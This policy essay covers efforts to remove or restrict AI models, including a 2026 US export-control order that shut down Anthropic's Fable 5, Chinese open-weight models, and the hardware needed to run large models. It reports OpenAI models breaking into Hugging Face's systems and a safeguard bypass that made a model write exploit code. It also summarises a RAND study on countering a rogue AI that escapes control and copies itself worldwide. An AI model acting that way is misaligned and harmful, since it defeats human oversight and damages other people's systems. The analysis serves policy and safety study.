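Civitai combined functions that piracy services usually split up. It was an index like kino.to, it stored files like Megaupload, and it also let people generate images on the site without installing anything. Its ban therefore took more away from ordinary users than a court took from Napster's users, who could switch to another free program.

| What the user loses | Ordinary user | Determined user |
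|---|---|---|
| The index, with sample images and ratings | No longer knows which models exist or which are any good | Hears about the new index from other users |
| The stored files | Has to find another source, and may give up | Often has a saved copy already |
| Image generation on the site | Needs a suitable computer and some technical skill | Already runs models at home |

Like kino.to, the archivists' replacement used an index that pointed to files on another company's servers. If Hugging Face had deleted the files, the index would have been full of dead links, as other sites were after Megaupload closed. If the index had disappeared, thousands of files called "Test model" would have remained on Hugging Face, but almost nobody could have told them apart.

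The reports on Civitai give the number of models, not the number of abusive images people made with them, so the effect on harm has to be estimated. In the bounty data, Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active 20% of people who requested deepfakes of real people made 56% of the requests. If a ban stopped everyone except that 20%, requests would fall by 44%, although the number of people making them would fall by 80%. In practice, a ban would not separate the two groups so cleanly.

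Replacing a lost host is also much cheaper for adapters than for large language models. If the average adapter takes up 200 megabytes, all 50,000 models Civitai deleted would fit into 10 terabytes, less than some single hard disks can hold. Megaupload's collection was 2,500 times as large. A volunteer could store all the deleted models at home and would need Hugging Face mainly to distribute them.

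A large language model takes up far more space. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2025, is nearly 700 gigabytes, so sending it to 1,000 people means transferring about 700 terabytes. Hugging Face lets people download such files for free, and few volunteers could afford to do the same from their own servers. People also share model weights by BitTorrent, but an unpopular model, like an unpopular film, could become hard to find there once the main host deletes it.

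## Government orders against AI models in 2026

Companies and campaign groups, rather than governments, prompted most of the removals from hosting sites. In June 2026 the US government ordered a developer to cut off foreigners' access to two hosted models, and within hours nobody could use them. The next month a Chinese company announced a powerful model and said when it would publish the weights. American officials were still debating their response on the day the company published them.

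### The June 12 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who use it to protect software from attack. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), the company now needed a licence to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere.

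The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use one to tell a company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but that the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

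Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States who were not permanent residents. A German student in Boston with an American bank card looks just like an American customer. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the models. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening.

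Commerce loosened the order in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after an outage of almost 19 days.

### What the government knew and what the law allowed

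The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser. In Sacks's account, the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and officials resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

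Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence and that the weaknesses were minor and already known. The statement didn't mention the exploit code. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight could write the same code.

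If that comparison is right, attackers could still get what this technique offered elsewhere after the shutdown. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, and the claim is specific enough to embarrass the company if false. Someone might still have been able to get more out of the technique than the comparison showed. The government also got the fix that, by Sacks's account, it had wanted all along. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

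The legal dispute is about whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Fable's users never receive the weights. They send questions and get answers, much as a cloud company's customers do, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

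Commerce's best reply would be that a model's answers can leak the technology through distillation, in which a developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the export rules already address a similar case. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. It's hard to see why distillation should be treated more strictly.

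Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, at least on paper, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. That theory would cover only some answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole. The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law went so far, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology.

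One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). One company sued over the order on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

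None of these legal weaknesses slowed the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disputed both the evidence and the procedure but complied the same evening. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter had threatened criminal charges. A company with offices, staff and customers in the United States will generally obey first and argue afterwards. The takedown was about as complete as any since 1999, and about as indiscriminate. By Anthropic's count, it cut off hundreds of millions of people over a technique that one group of testers had reported.

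### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings put it between first and third among all models, depending on the test, but Moonshot said that K3 trailed the best proprietary models. That seems right for hacking, where a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

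During the 11 days between announcement and publication, Moonshot still controlled the weights, and a single order could have kept them private. Only China's government could have given that order. Meanwhile, on July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported renewed efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. A few days later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table".

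Officials mentioned the Entity List more than any other option. It names foreign companies to which nobody may send American goods or technology without a licence. A source close to the administration told Axios that listing Chinese developers would effectively cut off American access to their models. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but it probably would not cut off access to downloadable weights, because somebody who downloads K3 from Hugging Face sends nothing to Moonshot. A listing could still reduce the model's use, because cautious corporate lawyers might advise against using it.

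*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two further options: sanctions and an order making hosts liable for the models they offer. Host liability would be the most direct option because it would affect the sites where Americans find and download the files. It would also place a heavy burden on Hugging Face and its prospective owner, Nvidia. Huang had already rejected the case for restrictions, saying "open-source models that are excellent should be used" (quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*). Milder options included keeping Chinese models out of government contracts and issuing security warnings about them.

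An outright ban faced several obstacles, but the government could probably have pushed K3 out of most big American businesses, because they have auditors and employees who might report a violation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called a ban nearly impossible to enforce, which is too pessimistic about large companies.

According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic didn't sign, though it too opposed a blanket ban on open weights. Chinese models also had defensive uses. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to use leading hosted models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight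 model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would normally have taken days.

Trade diplomacy also mattered. Even before K3, the administration had held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to a Reuters article carried by Malay Mail (2026). So the lack of action against Moonshot doesn't prove that officials thought action would fail.

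According to Notebookcheck, by July 24 Kratsios was explicitly defending open models, and there was no executive order, regulation or ban. In early December there was still no general federal ban on downloading or running K3. The most concrete new measure was a November rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, which restricts computing power but does not cover the published files.

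### The House report and the comparison with Huawei

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to replace it.

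IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the unusually specific information the investigators got from two companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

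DoorDash's six-month estimate is useful for anyone planning a recall. An order that took effect immediately, like the one to Anthropic, would break a service that depends on the recalled model. To avoid this, a government would have to allow a long transition, during which the model would stay in use. But the estimate also suggests that the Huawei comparison exaggerates the cost of removal, since replacing a language model doesn't require physical work on phone masts.

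Finding the models would be harder than finding Huawei's equipment. Phone companies bought that equipment, so there were invoices. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, and the committees acknowledge that spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". A government can't set a deadline for removing a model that neither it nor the company knows is there, perhaps inside a supplier's software.

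The chairs also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), but they give no comparable estimate for a ban introduced now. Restrictions on contractors are easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government can demand an inventory as a condition of payment.

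Their other main proposal is to build American open models that can compete on price and performance. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). Cheap legal streaming did more than blocking to reduce music piracy, and an American model as good as the Chinese ones might likewise draw most businesses away from them. But people who want a model without safeguards could modify the American one too.

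### Export controls after publication

Khawam argues in a September article that export controls can still work after a model's weights are openly published, if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The weights file is a poor target, for legal as well as practical reasons. American export rules generally exclude technology that is already freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that it did not apply to published open-weight models. Officials reasoned that the benefits of publishing such models still outweighed the risks. The Trump administration withdrew the whole rule that May.

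In June 2026 Commerce could switch off a hosted model that its developer still controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9 without restrictions, Commerce would have had a weaker legal case on June 12 and no practical way to recover the copies.

Khawam's reasoning makes more sense for what users of a published model still have to get from others. Suppose a foreign company downloads K3 and wants to offer it to a million customers. It may need American chips or space in an American company's data centre, and a licence requirement for either could prevent or limit the service. The requirement wouldn't affect a small group that owns a suitable machine.

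### Powers to withdraw or recall a model

The European Union has the most explicit recall power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The obligations apply only from August 2027 for developers of models already on the market before August 2025.

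The Act borrowed the idea of recall from product safety law. A carmaker knows roughly who bought a car and can ask them to bring it back. Moonshot could close its download page and its own service in Europe, and could ask other hosts to delete their copies, but it has no list of the people who hold K3. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had warned that existing rules were not equipped for models that nobody can recall. National authorities in Europe can act against dangerous AI products, including some built on downloaded models, so they can reach the businesses involved.

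American law has no general recall power for AI models, so officials would have to combine powers that Congress created for other purposes.

| Power | What it allows | Who could still act after publication |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | The developer, but only for its own service and downloads |
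| "Is informed" letter, used in June 2026 | BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately | Companies that export chips or other controlled items |
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send American goods or technology to a named company | The developer's suppliers |
| Economic sanctions | The Treasury can forbid dealings with a named company | Banks, customers and business partners of the developer |
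| Rules on technology from foreign adversaries | Commerce can restrict imports and use of foreign technology | American hosts and businesses that offer the model |
| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House | Would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology | Cloud companies with foreign customers |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 | Intended to let the government shut down a rogue AI | Companies running the model, if they can be identified |

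The rules on foreign adversaries' technology seem to fit best for a Chinese model used in America. Harvard Law Review points out that the executive order behind them was designed for imports, so it was a poor basis for restricting Fable but suits K3 much better. In 2024 the Commerce Department used these rules to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Existing users could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working just as well.

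Sanctions would stop Americans from paying Moonshot. They would do much less to stop them from downloading a free file, and the law behind most sanctions has an exception for "informational materials". The plaintiff in the June lawsuit has already argued that this exception covers Fable and its answers. A new law that required a licence to publish weights would raise a similar constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

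Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The models in the break-in belonged to OpenAI, so the government had a company it could send an order to. If a similar model were running from a downloaded copy on rented servers, the government would first need to find the cloud company.

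### China's possible limits

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government could do more to block the next one than any US or EU agency. It can order a developer not to release a model while the developer still has the only copy. In July 2026, Uren wrote that the Chinese government was reportedly considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. Uren expected it to lose patience with companies that publish ever more powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

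Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is more cautious. Observers had predicted a crackdown since early 2025, but open-weight releases continued. In a speech on July 17, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some took as a decision to let the releases continue, but he also called for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reads the two statements as a familiar Chinese formula that insists on both development and security, and concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

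Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models, though these may not last. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said in late 2025 that being open was necessary "right now" for people to use its models. A company that has won enough customers may prefer to keep its best model on its own servers and charge for it, even without an order from Beijing.

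A Chinese restriction would apply to future models but would not remove the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, that gap would probably widen, and defenders with access to newer hosted models would gain an advantage over attackers who had to rely on old downloads. The size of that advantage would depend on developers elsewhere, because a Chinese export rule would not apply to open-weight models from companies such as OpenAI, which has also published some.

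## The hardware a distributed model needs to keep running

Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 can keep the file whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but very few of them can run it at home. An ordinary laptop can play a pirated film or run some small models, but K3 needs a server with eight of the most powerful chips on the market.

### How much memory a model takes

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. A simple formula gives the amount:

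memory ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually train a model with 2 bytes per parameter, or weight. They often round the weights to half a byte each afterwards, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The working memory mostly holds a record of the conversation so far. This record grows with every token (a word or part of a word), and each person using the model at the same time needs a separate record.

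K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes each. According to Featherless, a company that sells access to open-weight models, Moonshot prepared the model for rounding during its later training, so users lose little by running it at about half a byte per parameter. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot left some of the parameters at 2 bytes.

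A user posting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page calculated which servers can hold the K3 file. Eight Nvidia B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, have 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves about 740 gigabytes for working memory. Eight Nvidia B200 chips can't hold the file, so a B200 owner needs sixteen. AMD has published instructions for running K3 on eight of its MI355X chips.

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025, has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes each or 4 gigabytes at half a byte each. The model also uses about 147 kilobytes of working memory per token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 1.5 gigabytes. With the 4-gigabyte version, the total is under 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

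| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as people usually run them | 1.56 terabytes | About 4 gigabytes |
| Chips | Eight B300 or eight MI355X | A laptop's own processor |
| Price | About $47 an hour to rent, or $410,000 a year | The price of the laptop |
| Power at full load | About 11 kilowatts for eight MI355X chips, as much as nine average American homes | Roughly 30 to 60 watts |
| Speed for one user | 118 to 370 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB300 chips | At most about 25 tokens a second |

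The rental price comes from Spheron, a marketplace for rented chips, and other sellers may charge more or less. Spheron also estimates that K3 needs 1,515 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, including working memory. That is less than the size of the model file alone, so estimates of this kind can easily be several per cent off.

### What one server or one laptop can do

The laptop's speed is limited by how fast it can read its memory. The processor has to read all 4 gigabytes of weights for each token, and a typical laptop can read about 100 gigabytes a second, so it can generate about 25 tokens a second.

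K3 consists largely of 896 blocks called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. The computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory, because the next token may require different experts. K3 therefore needs an enormous amount of memory but, for its size, not much computing.

*Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post, proposes running K3 more cheaply on an old two-processor server filled with ordinary memory, with a graphics card doing part of the work. Such a server can read about 410 gigabytes a second, and K3 needs to read at least 52 gigabytes per token, so it could produce at most about 8 tokens a second, and probably fewer in practice. That would be very slow for a business but tolerable for one patient person. The hardware requirement therefore limits how many people can use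 K3 and how fast it runs, but only loosely limits who can use it at all.

Suppose a gang rents a server with eight chips that generates 370 tokens a second. Writing 500-token messages one after another, it would produce about 64,000 a day for $1,120 in rent, or less than 2 cents each. It could produce far more by writing many at once. A commercial service needs more hardware. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use. Renting 64 at Spheron's price would cost about $3.3 million a year.

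A laptop running Qwen3-8B at 20 tokens a second would write about 3,500 messages a day, and a model that size writes well enough for fraudulent emails. Hardware therefore does little to limit harms that need only a small model. It matters for work that only a large model does well, such as finding new weaknesses in software, especially when that work takes millions of tokens.

### Splitting a model between distant machines

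People who can't get a suitable server could try to pool smaller machines. A language model computes in a fixed sequence of layers, so each machine can hold a few consecutive layers. For each token, the machines run their layers in order, each sending its result to the next. The last machine produces the token and sends it back to the first, which can then start on the next one. Each message is some tens of kilobytes, which a home connection can carry easily.

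Delay is a much bigger problem than capacity. K3's file would fill 49 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Suppose volunteers use 60 cards, one per home, to leave room for working memory, and a message takes 30 milliseconds to get from one home to the next. Each token requires a trip round the chain, which takes 1.8 seconds even if the computing takes no time, so a 500-token answer would take 15 minutes.

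Speculative decoding can speed this up. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. In tests on GB300 chips, this roughly tripled K3's speed, from 118 to 370 tokens a second. If it cut the number of trips around the volunteers' chain by the same factor, the volunteers would get about 1.7 tokens a second.

Those GB300 results are the best measured speeds for K3, and they come from chips at most a few metres apart. Real systems that run models over the internet have been slow. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, ran the BLOOM model on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second, and K3 has 16 times as many parameters as BLOOM.

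An AI agent that needs a million tokens to break into a company's network would finish in 45 minutes at 370 tokens a second, but would need almost a week on the volunteers' chain. The chain handles many small jobs better, because the first machine can start on a second request while the others are still working on the first. It could serve sixty people at once, with each waiting 15 minutes for an answer. A spammer might accept that wait, but handling requests in parallel wouldn't speed up an agent that has to finish each step before it can choose the next.

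Volunteers also switch off their computers, and a model with a missing layer produces no output. If each of the 60 machines is online 99% of the time, all of them are online together only 55% of the time, so the group would need spare copies of every layer. Interruptions matter less to BitTorrent users, who can keep the pieces of a film they already have and wait a day for a missing one. Investigators could also join the chain and return wrong results, much as researchers fed false addresses to peer-to-peer botnets.

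Splitting K3 between two data centres works much better, because each token crosses only two long links. With four B300 chips in each building and the same 30-millisecond delay, the model could produce about 15 tokens a second, or around 45 with speculative decoding. An operator worried about losing one site could therefore split a model between two countries with a bearable loss of speed, but would still need the same scarce chips.

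### Who could refuse to run it

Most people who use a model as large as K3 will depend on a chain of companies, each of which could turn them away.

| Company | What it can refuse | What it can tell about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference reseller, which runs the model and sells the answers | Access to the model | Everything, because it loads the weights and receives the questions |
| Cloud company, which rents out machines | The machines | The customer's account, payments and number of chips, but not necessarily the model |
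| Data centre, which provides space and electricity | Space and power | Often only who its direct tenant is |
| Chip maker | New chips, repairs and software updates | Very little after the sale |

Resellers are the easiest to pressure. They advertise the models they offer, and stopping one takes a few minutes. Sharma adds that K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot should therefore know who its largest hosts are, and it has a contract it could use against them. Small or secretive hosts have no such agreement.

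Cloud companies are harder to use as a chokepoint because customers have so many to choose from. Spheron alone combines offers from more than five data centre operators and bills by the minute. A supplier of top chips is harder to replace than spammers' web hosts were, but easier to replace than their banks. Far fewer companies offer such chips than offer web space, but a customer rejected by one company can try another the same day, if the other has chips available.

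Nvidia dominates chip design far more than any cloud company dominates chip rental, but a chip maker controls only future sales. K3 already runs on chips from both Nvidia and AMD, so both companies would have to refuse to sell. Chinese chips are another option. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their products the day it came out in spring 2026.

### Duties to know the customer

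American export rules make some of these companies check who their customers are. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, almost automatically refused licences to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, until January 2026, when it began considering them. In return, BIS requires the buyer to screen its customers so that nobody on a prohibited list can use the chips remotely. The applicant has to name any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

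The rule left a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in, say, Malaysia without importing any. BIS had said in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that it considered cloud computing outside the export rules, and that view still applied. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre could therefore let foreigners remotely use chips that nobody could have legally shipped to them.

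A new rule narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, and chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later switched to these customers. Data centres that already served them have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

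"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. AMD rates the MI355X at 10,100 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which comes to 40,400 units. The threshold is therefore about 300 of these chips, or 37 servers that could each run K3. Data centres that work together as a single system have to add up their totals.

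A threshold that high suits the rule's stated purpose. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models. Training takes far more chips than inference. A Chinese company could rent the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for serving K3 and use only about a fifth of the allowance, if the data centre had no other such customers.

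Both rules also depend on who the customer is, regardless of which model the customer runs. Neither covers a German fraudster who rents eight chips. They do require data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers. A government could build on the resulting records to cut off a particular model, but it would need a new rule to do so.

### Whether a provider can tell which model a customer runs

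A reseller always knows which model a customer is using, because it runs the model itself. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine may have only indirect evidence of what the customer is running. It might notice a customer download 1.56 terabytes from Hugging Face and then use exactly eight high-memory chips, but a customer with a different model of similar size would look much the same. A customer could also upload the weights in encrypted form.

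If the cloud company can read the disk, it can compare each file's hash with a list of banned models, as Hugging Face could have done with the deepfake adapters. But rounding the weights differently or training the model a little further changes the hash. Some recent chips can also encrypt their memory while they work, which lets banks and hospitals rent machines without trusting the owner but would hide a banned model too.

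Rental companies could ask customers to declare which models they run, and could act on complaints about what the machines do. Requiring a declaration would stop companies that fear an audit, but criminals would lie, and the provider might not find out until a victim traced an attack to the rented machine. Rental companies can therefore cut off a customer someone else has identified more easily than they can find the model themselves.

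### How fast the requirement shrinks

In late September 2026, Roodman and Bye estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

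If serving some dangerous capability to a certain number of customers costs $100,000 today, and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the same service would cost about $7,700 in one year and $590 in two. A government could not rely on the price of hardware for long to keep this capability rare.

That calculation assumes that the fall continues at the same rate, but Roodman and Bye found that it usually slows for any one level of performance. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. The calculation also equates a benchmark score with useful work and price with cost, although AI companies may be selling some answers at a loss.

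Other researchers measured slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared more than 21,000 posted prices and found that they roughly halved each year after adjusting for the models' quality. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens to reach an answer. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changed Zhu's yearly rate by about two thirds.

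Zhu measured prices across the market, whereas Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a score. Roodman and Bye's method is closer to the attacker's problem, since an attacker would also look for the cheapest way. But many of the cheapest models are hosted, and their owners can refuse service.

An operator's costs depend most on which other models they can switch to. The 725-fold fall in the price of answering science questions came from replacing o3 with another model. An operator who insists on K3 still has to store 1.56 terabytes of weights, and the cost of that falls mainly as chips and software improve. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance AI companies get per dollar spent on chips grows by about 49% a year.

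| Yearly change | What $100,000 of service costs after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold fall (Roodman and Bye, average) | $7,700 | $590 |
| 5-fold fall (Gundlach and colleagues, lower end) | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 4.7-fold fall (Roodman and Bye, two-year-old capability) | $21,000 | $4,500 |
| Halving (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $48,000 | $23,000 |
| 49% more performance per dollar (Epoch AI, chips only) | $67,000 | $45,000 |

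Chips and memory have been scarce in 2026, which pushes costs up. If the shortage doubled rents over the next year, the first row would come to about $15,400 instead of $7,700, so the capability would still become much cheaper. The last row would rise to about $134,000, so K3 itself would become more expensive to run. Old servers full of ordinary memory would also cost more.

A takedown aimed at one model's hardware could thus hold for years while new models made it pointless. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. If that is still true, a model running on an ordinary gaming computer could match K3's benchmark scores by about the summer of 2027. Small models can do worse on long, open-ended work than their scores suggest, so the delay may be longer for the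 most dangerous uses. The delay also depends on whether companies keep publishing strong small models.

### Emergency options against a rogue AI

Refusing service to one customer at a time works only if companies can find the customer's account. They might not find it in time if an AI system escaped human control and copied itself to machines around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do on its own, worldwide and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI so dangerous that a government would accept enormous damage to stop it.

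The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, where it creates high voltages in wires and can destroy connected electronics. The pulse would exceed three quarters of its full strength only in an area of about 100,000 square kilometres directly below the explosion. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with a pause after each one for the atmosphere to recover.

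An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might not disable the hardware. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could cut off electricity to the AI and to everyone else who relies on the grid. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be a viable option.

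Vermeer examines three ways of shutting down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies.

- The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the other three in allied countries, so this may be the easiest to arrange. Other computers keep copies of the records, however, and most look-ups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly.
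- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Hitting the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and the main cable groups would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, besides satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

Any of these would damage hospitals, banks, power companies and armed forces that rely on the internet. They would also leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to coordinate the hunt for those copies without the internet.

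Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the AI, somewhat like the police commands that removed botnets, but without a built-in uninstall function. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative. A tool with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might itself escape control, but strict limits might cause it to lose. The tool's best advantage could be hardware, because a government could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

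The study concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. It excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because they lack global reach. Yet Vermeer says such measures would probably be better wherever authorities can identify the target.

How often operators could shut down a distributed model depends on its size. An AI as large as K3 can't run at full speed on stolen laptops. It needs servers like those that cloud companies rent out, in buildings with known addresses and large electricity bills. Operators could switch off those servers without disconnecting a continent from the internet, if they knew which ones the AI was using. If an equally capable model could run on a gaming computer, there would be millions of possible machines to search.

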